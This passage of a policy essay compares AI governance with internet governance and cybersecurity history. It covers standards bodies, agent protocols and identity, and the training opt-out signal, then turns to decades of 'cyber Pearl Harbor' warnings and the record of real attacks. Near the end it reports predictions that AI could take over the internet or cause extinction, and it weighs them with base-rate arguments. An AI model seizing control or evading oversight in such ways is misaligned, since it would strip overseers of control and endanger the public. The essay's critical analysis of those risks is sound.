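Finally, people wanted "one world, one Internet", and Mok doubts that any sane person wants one world with one AI. Most users and governments want more models to choose from. When a government talks about internet sovereignty, people think of shutdowns, whereas many countries see AI sovereignty as a way to protect their autonomy and languages. Mok concludes that ICANN cannot be a model for AI governance.

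The need for uniqueness is probably the most important of these conditions. Registries sign contracts with ICANN because they need an entry in the root zone. Without that need, the right people at the right time could still have produced an admired discussion group, but registries would have had no such reason to sign. An equally able and public-spirited group working on AI would have nothing comparable to withhold.

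Komaitis, writing after the first Global Dialogue, puts more weight on the lack of a shared purpose. Democracies and autocracies fought over online censorship and surveillance, but both wanted networks to be able to connect, and internet standards and institutions developed around that aim. He thinks governments have no such shared aim for AI, because they can't agree whether it is mainly a source of economic growth, a scientific tool, a strategic weapon or a commercial platform, or whether to speed it up or restrain it.

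He is right about the disagreement, but a shared aim would not be enough. Even if every government and developer sincerely wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe, each would still prefer that the others bear the losses from delay. Interoperability, by contrast, required little sacrifice from most networks, because a network benefited as soon as it connected to the others.

### The argument for using internet experience anyway

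Komaitis (2023) draws three lessons from the internet in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*. Governments and companies can't answer all the questions alone, so they need a process in which others contribute knowledge and correct mistakes. Poorer countries should take part from the beginning, because the internet community has spent years trying to close a digital divide that opened early. Civil society also needs to be included, because it has reminded states and companies of people's rights.

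These lessons still hold despite the objections above because they are about how to make good rules rather than why anyone would obey them. Mok agrees with much of this. He thinks AI governance lacks bottom-up decision-making and power-sharing, and that people should look for new ways to achieve both.

Mallik Tatipamula of the telecoms company Ericsson and Vint Cerf of Google, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, make a more ambitious proposal. In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, they call for an "IETF for AI" and neutral registries of model and agent identifiers. They recall that the internet's protocols beat a more elaborate rival because they were simple and anyone could deploy them. They also say that neutral governance, with no company or government owning the protocols, created the trust that let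 the network spread across borders.

Their main worry is fragmentation, meaning agents and models that can't work together. An IETF for AI could help with that, but it would do less about a model that helps someone build a weapon, because such a model can be dangerous without communicating with any other. A registry of models would face the same limit. Developers could agree to use it, but an unregistered model would still run.

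### Four bodies that do part of the work

Several organisations already write standards for AI or test frontier models:

| Body | Members | Output | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI committee of ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations (2017) | National standards bodies, including those of the United States and China | International standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation | None, unless a customer or a law requires a standard |
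| Joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2021) | European national standards bodies | Standards to support the EU AI Act | Companies that follow the approved standards benefit from a legal presumption that they comply with the Act |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Large developers; Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it | Technical reports and shared safety practices | None |
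| Network of government AI institutes (2024) | At its launch, nine countries and the EU, without China | Joint tests and work on common testing methods | None |

ISO and IEC have the widest membership, but an ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop. ISO/IEC 42001 also mainly covers process, such as who in a company assesses risks and how the company keeps records, and sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, told the 2025 panel that the field needs "that kind of rigor but in a much shorter timeline", as Acosta reports.

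The EU's AI Act gives European standards legal backing, but the standards are late. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish them by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, partly because the standards weren't ready.

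Frontier models come under a different part of the Act, for which the Commission organised a voluntary code of practice. More than a thousand participants helped write it. Most of the largest American and European model companies have signed it, according to Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026).

The Frontier Model Forum could move fastest, since its members can adopt a practice as soon as they agree on it. Meserole pointed to the 15 or 16 companies that promised at a summit in Seoul to identify intolerable risks and plan for them. But each company writes its own plan and judges its own compliance. The Forum's founders are all American, and outsiders have no vote.

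The government institutes are the best candidates to become stewards of testing methods, because they have staff who test frontier models and they don't sell models themselves. But they have no general right to see a model before its release, and they depend on their governments' priorities. The American institute has changed its name twice since 2025, from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still issues safety guidance, but *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which it helped NIST, NSA and CISA write, is voluntary.

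One workable arrangement might be for the institutes to develop tests and revise them every few months, and for the ISO committee, where China has a vote, to later turn the methods that last into international standards. A government would still have to require developers to take the tests, because otherwise developers could ignore the institutes' methods.

### Agents need common protocols

The internet precedent works much better for agents, because an agent has to work with software other people wrote. If ten kinds of agent each need a custom connection to 100 services, programmers have to write 1,000 connections. With a common protocol, each agent and each service needs only one, or 110 in total. If a company ignored the protocol, its agent couldn't book a flight or open a file, and the company would lose customers, much as the maker of an incompatible web browser would.

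Two such protocols already have wide support. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect models with outside tools and data, and Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 to let agents work with each other. Both now belong to projects at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software.

The version of MCP dated 28 July 2026 is stateless, so a server no longer has to remember a session with each agent. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes this as a break with earlier versions that matters most to services running on many servers. Such a service can now send each request to any free server.

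Engineers from Nokia, Huawei, Cisco, China Mobile and Alibaba proposed further work on agent protocols at the IETF's meeting in Vienna in July. They wanted to help agents keep track of a shared task when it involves several companies or mixes speech, text and large files. For example, if a person tells an agent to cancel a hotel but keep the flight, the cancellation has to reach the right parties, perhaps through several other agents, without changing the rest of the trip.

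The participants' show of hands appears in IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026):

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 |
| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 |
| Is the proposed scope correct? | 38 | 124 |
| Would you write or review documents? | 137 | 17 |
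| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 |

The last two rows show that more than three times as many people offered to work on the documents as on the software, which is a bad sign for an organisation that relies on running code. One participant asked why the people behind MCP and A2A, which already handle shared context at scale, would rebuild their systems on a new IETF layer. Another suggested waiting until others had a proof of concept and then filling the gaps. An MCP developer offered changes to the draft charter, so the two communities may still cooperate, but for now the Linux Foundation's projects have the software that people use.

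Other organisations are also at work, and the IETF held a session in March just to map the various efforts, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, has a community group on agent protocols that met in late 2025 (W3C, *public-agentprotocol* mailing list, 2025). Such groups are open to anyone, and their reports are not official W3C standards. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) names six other standards organisations in the field but finds less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect.

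In February 2026, the U.S. standards agency NIST started an initiative on AI agents that supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns that fragmentation could hold back adoption and gives "cementing U.S. dominance" as a goal. That goal could make other countries wary of standards they would otherwise welcome.

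### Whose agent is it?

A common protocol lets a website interpret an agent's request, but it doesn't determine whether the website should grant it. The IETF discussed this question in November in two working groups and a separate session on tracing delegated actions. One of the groups maintains OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password.

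Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the participants found existing standards imprecise about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The difference matters when an agent creates a second agent to do part of a job. A bank may know exactly which program is asking for a transfer but not whether the customer allowed it. Conversely, a shop can confirm that an agent may spend $200 without learning who gave it the money.

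In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) want records that show how authority passed from one agent to another, and permissions that a company can withdraw if an agent starts behaving oddly. Flanagan worries about what such records would reveal. Someone might ask an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs to know all these details, but a common identifier could let someone combine them.

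A participant at the Vienna meeting also pointed out that the credentials agents use expire, so an investigator may later be unable to find out who was responsible for an agent. Technical standards can preserve the link between an agent and whoever was responsible for it, but somebody has to decide how long to keep that information and who may look it up. NIST is also working on the design of agent identity systems, as in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

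### Four companies and a training opt-out

Websites have long used a robots.txt file to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which parts of the site to leave alone. The IETF started a working group in January 2025 to let publishers also express preferences about AI. The group planned to finish by September, but its final call for comments brought fundamental objections. One was that AI is a technique, not a purpose, so a preference against "AI" resembles a preference against a programming language. Search engines use AI throughout, so a publisher who refused it might disappear from search results.

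The group therefore tried to define purposes instead, such as training a model or showing search results, as the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains. In March 2026 a participant reported that the group made progress at its special meetings but little between them, according to the IETF's minutes. By November, Cooper writes, it had nearly settled on definitions of training and search but was still arguing about other uses, such as a model looking up a page to answer a question.

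In late October, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would support a simpler proposal by an Anthropic employee. In *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, Kelley suggests that a site name a purpose in the robots.txt line that normally names a crawler. A publisher could then use one rule to refuse AI training by all participating companies, instead of keeping a list of their crawlers. Many existing crawlers could read the rule because the file's grammar stays the same.

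Kelley's document has no official standing at the IETF, which receives more than 1,000 such drafts a year. But Cooper expects it may become the standard in practice if the four companies deploy it by 2027, as they have promised. She also notes that it offers no matching signal for search, although Google and Microsoft together have almost all of the web search market. The companies have adopted the part they could agree on while the working group is still debating the rest.

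The format of this signal is a matter of compatibility, but obeying it is closer to a safety measure, because a crawler that ignores it still works and collects more data. Flanagan points out that the IETF group doesn't try to enforce preferences or check whether companies respect them, and OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the company's participation as voluntary. The companies had outside reasons to agree, including years of lawsuits by publishers. Those that signed the EU's code of practice had also committed to respecting machine-readable preferences. This suggests that a standard that puts its adopters at a disadvantage can spread if courts and regulators are already pressing them.

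### What could take the place of the root

To have ICANN's leverage, an AI steward would need to control something that developers can't do without, and none of the candidates would work quite as well as the root zone does for ICANN.

Advanced chips come closest to being a scarce resource, since TSMC makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. A government could make chip sales conditional on safety tests, but chips keep working after they are sold, so this would mainly affect future training. Datysgeld adds that open models can already do many legal and illegal tasks on a consumer graphics card. The leading open-weight models are far too large for such a card, so some control at the frontier is still possible.

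Cloud access has the advantage that a provider can end it at any time. A rule that cloud companies may serve only developers who pass certain tests would bind many smaller firms but constrain the largest ones less. Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop models themselves, so they would be enforcing the rule against their own staff and their competitors.

Insurers have played this role in shipping, where an owner who wants cover generally needs a certificate from a society that inspects ships. They could do the same for companies that deploy AI agents, because accidents involving agents will be frequent enough to price. But nobody has a record of losses from which to price an AI catastrophe, and the damage could exceed what any insurer can pay. A rich developer can also go without insurance unless the law requires it.

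Governments already know how to use market access as leverage over companies. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw the model from the EU. Few large companies would give up their EU customers to avoid a test. But a company could still train a dangerous model and use it only internally, and people in Europe could still download open-weight models from elsewhere.

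Agents may create one more choke point, because they need access to other people's websites and payment systems. Card companies require shops to follow a common data security standard, and a shop that refuses risks fines or losing the ability to take cards. Banks and large websites could similarly accept only agents whose operators keep logs and submit to outside tests. This would not stop a model from giving a user dangerous advice, but it could reduce the damage that agents do on other people's systems.

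The companies guarding those systems would have their own interests. Flanagan notes that an agent that compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement threatens some existing businesses. A website could therefore block a rival's agent and cite safety as the reason, and an outside body would need to be able to check that claim.

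## What followed the warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor

Proposals to restrict frontier AI often rest on warnings of disasters that have not happened yet, a kind of argument with a longer history in cyber security. Since 1991, American officials and security specialists have warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor, a surprise cyberattack that cripples a country's infrastructure and causes physical destruction. The name refers to Japan's 1941 attack on the American fleet in Hawaii, which killed about 2,400 people. No known cyberattack has caused comparable harm.

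### What the warnings predicted, and by when

Most of the warnings describe a similar disaster, but few include a timeframe. The latest in the table comes from Axios' *The Big One*, which asked seven former officials and security experts in February 2026 what a major attack using AI would look like.

| Year | Who gave the warning | What they expected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, to Congress | "An electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen" | No date |
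| 1997 | John Hamre, deputy defence secretary | An electronic attack on the United States | "Some time in the future" |
| 2012 | Leon Panetta, defence secretary | Derailed trains, contaminated water and blackouts, together with a physical attack | No date |
| 2013 | Janet Napolitano, homeland security secretary | A "cyber 9/11" that could cut off water, electricity and gas | Possibly "imminently" |
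| 2014 | 61 percent of 1,642 people, many of them technology experts, who answered a Pew Research Center survey | An attack causing great loss of life, or damage or theft in the tens of billions of dollars | By 2025 |
| 2026 | Michael Hayden, former CIA director | An attack on a scale not seen before | "Maybe one year, five years?" |

Panetta's speech of October 2012 is the best-known warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", although he had already used the phrase "many times", according to Garamone (2012), in *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense*. In the transcript, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012), Panetta says attackers could take control of critical switches and derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate the water in major cities or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. He used the phrase for the combined result of the worst case, in which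 attackers would do several of these things at once, disable military communications and also attack physically.

Panetta's evidence was real but much less dramatic than his warning. A virus had just ruined 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and intruders had gained access to the control systems of some American infrastructure. Neither had killed anyone. Panetta was also urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill that would set basic standards for infrastructure companies. The Senate blocked the bill a month later.

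### Who spread the idea

Lawson and Middleton's *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019) is the fullest history of the phrase. It traces the phrase's use in American public debate from 1991 until just before Russia interfered in the 2016 election. The study combines a close reading of how speakers use the comparison to persuade people (rhetorical analysis) with sorting texts into categories to find patterns (content analysis).

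Lawson and Middleton found that the meaning of "cyber Pearl Harbor" hardly changed in 25 years. People who used the phrase nearly always meant catastrophic physical damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. Government officials did most to spread the idea, and news media repeated their claims uncritically. The officials were often vague about who would attack and offered little evidence. The two researchers add in an article for C4ISRNET that academic and industry experts criticised the warnings, but officials went on giving them.

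The expected attacker changed much more than the expected attack. *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, an earlier essay by Lawson, says that foreign spies were the main worry in the 1980s and terrorists in the 1990s. Attention moved to hostile states early in George W. Bush's presidency, back to terrorists after the attacks of September 2001, and then to Saddam Hussein's Iraq before the 2003 invasion. These shifts make it hard to believe that new intelligence about a particular enemy prompted the warnings each time, although officials may have had secret evidence that a study of public statements would miss.

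Lawson thinks officials exaggerate because fear gets attention for a problem that is partly real. Reid's dissertation on cyber conflict offers a more sympathetic explanation: governments can't easily tell offensive cyber operations from defensive ones. An official who finds foreign malware in a power company's network often doesn't know what it is for, and has good reason to consider the worst possibility.

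### What the major incidents did

The table covers the best-known cyberattacks since 2010 and one accident, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike.

| Incident | Main damage | Estimated cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Unknown | Months |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | Blackout for about 225,000 customers | No reliable estimate | Up to 6 hours for power; months for control systems |
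| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | Loss of about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity | No reliable estimate | About 75 minutes |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Locked files on more than 200,000 computers | Up to $4 billion | About a week in English hospitals |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Wiped computers in many countries | About $10 billion | 10 days for the shipping company Maersk to rebuild its network |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline | $4.4 million ransom, about half of it recovered, plus wider losses | 5 days to restart |
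| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Crashed 8.5 million Windows computers | $5.4 billion for large American companies | About a week for most machines |

Only Stuxnet destroyed industrial machinery on a large scale. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges until they broke, while showing their operators normal readings. Iran lost roughly a tenth of its installed centrifuges and replaced them within months.

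In Ukraine in 2015, hackers remotely opened circuit breakers, and engineers drove to the substations to close them by hand. The industrial security company Dragos later concluded that the hackers in the 2016 attack had also tried to disable devices that protect equipment from dangerous currents, which might have caused lasting damage when the engineers restored power. That part of the attack failed because of a programming error.

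The hackers who attacked Colonial Pipeline got into its business computers, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. The pipeline carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast, so drivers panicked and petrol stations ran dry.

The cost estimates are rough. The NotPetya figure comes from the White House, and the WannaCry figure is the top of a range that starts in the hundreds of millions. The CrowdStrike figure, from the insurer Parametrix, covers only Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Even so, NotPetya, the most expensive attack in the table, cost less than a tenth as much as Hurricane Katrina.

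The damage from NotPetya also falls short of the tens of billions of dollars specified in the Pew survey. The majority's forecast therefore looks wrong, unless years of trade secret theft count as a single attack.

Nobody has established that any of these incidents killed someone. Researchers who examined hospital records in England found no significant rise in deaths during WannaCry, although hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The best evidence of deaths comes from ordinary ransomware:

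- **London, 2024.** Criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that analyses blood samples for hospitals. A hospital trust later confirmed that the resulting delay to a blood test was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death.
- **The United States, 2016–2021.** Health economists compared patients in hospitals hit by ransomware with similar patients elsewhere. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 people covered by Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans.

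A long blackout would probably kill more people. In August 2003, overgrown trees and a software fault in an alarm system cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. One study attributed about 90 deaths in New York City to the blackout. Panetta's warning that a cyberattack on the grid could kill people was therefore reasonable, if attackers could cause a failure of that size.

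### The attacks on water and power in 2026

In July 2026, hackers attacked water systems across the United States while the country was at war with Iran. This looked more like Panetta's scenario than any earlier cyberattack on American soil, because it hit many utilities at once during a war. The attackers reached more than 30 water systems in Minnesota alone, according to *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026). The FBI confirmed attacks in at least seven states, and sources told ABC News that at least 12 were affected (*At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say*, 2026).

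The hackers tampered with small industrial computers that control pumps and valves. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mentioned lost water pressure and flooding in an alert, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, the attack shut down the treatment plant, and the town relied on its water tower until workers started the pump by hand a couple of hours later. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, crews kept the water running throughout. Officials near Atlanta briefly told residents to boil their water.

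The attackers apparently needed little skill. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*, reports that they went after devices that anyone could reach over the internet, some of which still had the manufacturer's default password. But Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told her he couldn't recall attackers ever disrupting the operations of so many targets at once. The American government had not officially blamed anyone by mid-August, although most experts suspected Iran.

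The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) reports that a small British power plant also went offline for four days in July after a cyberattack. The government then briefed energy companies on protecting themselves but said there was no threat to the wider electricity system, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*. The plant was down far longer than the Ukrainian grid had been, but the public was affected much less because other plants could supply the power.

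More attacks may follow. In December the security company Palo Alto Networks said that CyberAv3ngers, an Iran-linked group, had begun a campaign against American energy companies and was becoming more destructive (Geller, 2026, *U.S. energy utilities in crosshairs of Iran-linked hackers*). American officials warned in August that attackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device involved in the water attacks. Experts quoted in Axios's *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) said that AI mainly reduces the time and expertise needed to exploit old weaknesses.

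China's access to American infrastructure is a more serious concern than anything Iran has done. In 2024 American agencies said that the Chinese hackers they call Volt Typhoon had been inside the networks of power, water and transport companies, in some cases for at least five years. Officials believe China wants to be able to disrupt these services during a conflict, such as an invasion of Taiwan. China has not used the access to cause damage, so outsiders don't know how much it could do. An attack of this kind would be most likely during a war between the United States and another major power, and the years since 1991 have included no such war.

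### Why the predicted attack has not come

Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013) that the comparison with war was wrong. He defined an act of war as one that is violent, serves as a means to an end and has a political purpose, and no cyberattack he knew of met all three conditions. He classed cyberattacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion (attempts to undermine trust in an authority), and thought they often let governments pursue their aims with less violence. Computer code can't injure anyone directly, so an attacker who wants to kill has to take over something dangerous, such as a train or a chemical plant.

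Rid's account describes the attacks so far well, but it explains less about what could happen. Hackers who derailed a train full of chlorine would be committing sabotage by his definition, and could still kill hundreds of people.

Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) looks at what the attacker would gain. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet away while it conquered territory in Southeast Asia. A government that only caused a blackout would confuse its enemy for a few days and make it very angry. Gartzke expects serious cyberattacks to accompany conventional force, because soldiers can exploit the confusion before the victim recovers.

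The American raid on Caracas in January 2026 fits his argument. The lights went out as US forces arrived to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and President Trump credited "a certain expertise we have", according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026). But it is uncertain how much of the blackout hacking caused. Brumfield, in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, points to videos and photographs of physical damage to at least three substations.

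Gartzke's argument applies less well to terrorists who want destruction for its own sake, and Panetta had included extremist groups among the possible attackers. Lack of ability better explains why these groups have not carried out such an attack. In 2002, participants in "Digital Pearl Harbor", an exercise run by the US Naval War College and the research company Gartner, concluded that an attack of this kind would require about $200 million and five years of preparation.

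In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer explains why it is difficult to cause serious damage through hacking. Hackers have to work secretly inside systems that other people designed and control. They want to act fast, cause serious damage and keep control of the effects, but improving one of these usually makes at least one of the others worse. For instance, learning how to cause serious damage takes time, and a hacker who hurries is more likely to make a mistake or get caught.

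Ukraine provides examples of each problem. The hackers behind the 2015 blackout spent at least six months inside the power companies' networks before cutting power for a few hours. The more ambitious attack of 2016 partly failed. NotPetya did much more damage because it spread automatically, but the hackers could not confine it to Ukraine, and it also hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft. A crippling attack at a time the attacker chose would require speed, intensity and control together. Maschmeyer's theory doesn't rule out such an attack, but it implies that the attack would be an unattractive choice for a government that already has missiles.

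The usual explanation among officials is deterrence. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, told Axios that states know the United States would respond to a direct attack, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. This probably matters a great deal for China and Russia, which could do serious damage but have much to lose. But the explanation is hard to test, and deterrence did not stop the July attacks, if Iran was responsible. Iran was already at war with the United States, so a threat of retaliation had less force.

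Better defences are the least convincing explanation, at least for water systems. Panetta said in 2012 that his department was spending more than $3 billion a year on cyber security, but that spending did not lead small-town water plants to change their passwords. Under President Biden, the EPA tried to require basic cyber protection at water utilities, but it withdrew the rule after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

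Manual controls and spare capacity have a better record, having limited the damage in both Braham and Ukraine. An attacker would also have to study the American electricity system's three separate grids and thousands of utilities one by one, as the Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* points out. The column warns that AI could make that work much easier. It also cites Jon Wellinghoff, a former federal energy regulator, who says that losing nine substations could black out the whole country for more than 18 months. That estimate depends on physical destruction. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2014 that the memo behind it assumed saboteurs would also destroy a transformer factory.

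These explanations could all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about a war over Taiwan. If Gartzke is right, China would probably attack American infrastructure as it moved its forces, because it could then take advantage of the confusion. Deterrence would be weaker, since the two countries would already be fighting. Maschmeyer's theory suggests that many of the attacks would fail or cause less damage than planned. Nothing in the record so far shows which effect would be larger.

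### What the warnings missed and what they got right

Russia's interference in the 2016 American election damaged no infrastructure. Russian military hackers tricked Democratic Party officials into giving up their passwords, stole their emails and had them published during the campaign. Other Russians posed as Americans on social media. Such an attack works by changing what voters read, so protecting power stations does not stop it.

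Lawson and Middleton argue that constant worry about catastrophe had made it harder to notice such threats. They quote James Lewis, who compared the focus on infrastructure to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. The director of national intelligence, James Clapper, had told Congress before the election that a "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat.

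The warnings were not solely to blame, however. The FBI noticed the intrusion at the Democratic National Committee in September 2015 and phoned to report it, but the technician who answered wasn't sure the caller was really from the FBI. Months passed before the committee brought in specialists. The delay was mainly a failure to act on a specific report, and it could have happened without any warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor.

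Officials also underestimated crime. In 2012 Panetta called criminals a real threat but said attacks by states and extremists were the greater danger. Since then, criminals have shut down a major pipeline and disrupted hospitals badly enough to kill patients. They attack constantly because they make money from it, while a state that has access to a system may wait years for a reason to use it.

Panetta was right about the targets and about how poorly their owners protected them. Hackers have since disrupted power in Ukraine and water in the United States through the kind of control systems he described. He also asked for basic security standards for power plants, water treatment works and gas pipelines, but the United States had no mandatory cyber security rules for pipelines until May 2021, after hackers entered Colonial Pipeline's network through an old account that needed only a password.

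## What the cyber record implies for claims of AI catastrophe

The current warnings about AI may sound familiar to anyone who followed the warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a research leader at Anthropic, then estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, describes these warnings and replies that he worries more about people using AI to hurt other people.

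### The sceptics' case

In RUSI's *AI and Cyber* (2025), Tom Johansmeyer compares fears about AI with earlier fears of cyberwar. He begins in 1993, when few people had internet access and two RAND analysts, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, announced that cyberwar was coming. Almost 20 years later, Thomas Rid argued that it had never happened and probably never would. By then many people believed that a "big one" was imminent, and Johansmeyer thinks evidence has done little to change their minds. His main concern is AI-assisted hacking, but he sees the same fear of the unknown in warnings that AI could cause extinction.

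James Lewis, the former adviser to the UN's cyber experts, is blunter. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* he calls the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "nonsense with no basis in fact", and compares it to failed predictions of mass famine and of the world running out of oil. He doesn't discuss cyberattacks there, but he does in CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020). Together, the three articles make a stronger argument than any of them does alone:

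1. For decades, officials and specialists predicted a cyber catastrophe. Some had access to secret intelligence, and they could point to real weaknesses in real systems.
2. The catastrophe didn't come, because a weakness is not enough. Someone also needs the skill and the desire to exploit it on a large scale, and people repair the damage.
3. Many of those giving the warnings had a reason to exaggerate. The author of one of the first reports later admitted that he had hoped to scare people into action.
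4. The fear led to bad policy. It took attention from more ordinary dangers, and Johansmeyer thinks it encouraged governments to rely on deterrence, which risks escalation.
5. People who warn about AI are doing the same thing. They take real weaknesses, extrapolate to a disaster and often gain from the attention, so governments should heavily discount what they say.

Lewis adds that laws based on exaggerated fear would slow economic growth, which would hurt poor people more than rich ones. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) similarly criticizes a British minister's plan to warn that Russia was ready to "cripple Britain" with cyberattacks, calling such language a distraction from more urgent and practical work.

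Johansmeyer also objects to the wording of the warnings. People write that AI "could" or "may" do something, as they did about cyber war, because they have little experience to go on. Amodei's sentence about the internet, for example, includes a timeframe, which few of the cyber warnings did, but if the internet is working normally in September 2027, he can still say that a takeover was possible. Hubinger's estimate is no easier to check, since he too presumably expects humanity to survive the decade.

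The argument about motives is less persuasive. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that many people at these companies sincerely believe AI could kill everyone, and thinks investors give them more money every time they say so. Both may be true. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a warning carefully, but it doesn't make the warning false.

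Lewis's list of past panics is also weak evidence, because he chose only predictions that he thinks failed, and one of them arguably didn't. He cites a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, and answers that Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. But that figure counts only reported deaths, and the World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The cyber warnings are a better test, since many people made nearly the same prediction for decades and anyone can check what followed.

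### What 35 quiet years can prove

A formula by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how reassuring the cyber record is. Suppose that no event since 1991 counts as the predicted catastrophe, which makes 35 quiet years. Laplace's rule begins by treating every possible yearly risk, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely. It then gives more weight to the risks that fit the record better. The result is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a catastrophe and one without:

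(0 + 1) / (35 + 2) = 1/37, or about 2.7 percent for the next year.

If the next year is quiet too, the estimate falls to 1/38 for the year after that, then to 1/39, and so on. The chance that all ten of the next years are quiet is therefore:

36/37 × 37/38 × … × 45/46 = 36/46, or about 78 percent.

That leaves a chance of about 22 percent that at least one catastrophe happens within the decade.

A second calculation shows which yearly risks the record rules out. If the risk is *p* each year, the chance of 35 quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁵. Statisticians often reject a value of *p* if it would make the actual result less than 5 percent likely. The chance of 35 quiet years falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 8.2 percent, so the record can't exclude a yearly risk of 8 percent.

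| If the yearly risk were | Chance of 35 quiet years | Chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 1% |
| 1% | 70% | 10% |
| 2% | 49% | 18% |
| 5% | 17% | 40% |
| 8% | 5% | 57% |
| 20% | 0.04% | 89% |

Someone who thought in 1991 that the risk of a cyber catastrophe was 20 percent a year was almost certainly wrong. But the record is nearly useless for distinguishing an annual risk of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent, even though the higher risk would justify spending far more on prevention.

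The figure of 22 percent is an artefact of the method. The rule would give the same chance of aliens landing in the next ten years, because none have landed in the past 35. It also starts from an average risk of 50 percent a year, which nobody believed. Another common starting point, the Jeffreys prior, would lower the estimate for next year from 2.7 to 1.4 percent. The record alone sets a rough upper limit on the risk, and people have to use what they know about attackers and their targets to judge how far below that limit the risk is.

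Both calculations also assume that the process creating the risk stays the same from year to year. Applying them to AI further assumes that AI catastrophes would come about in much the same way as cyber ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that an insurer can predict a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Past elections and wars are a less reliable guide to future ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no suitable reference class for human extinction caused by AI.

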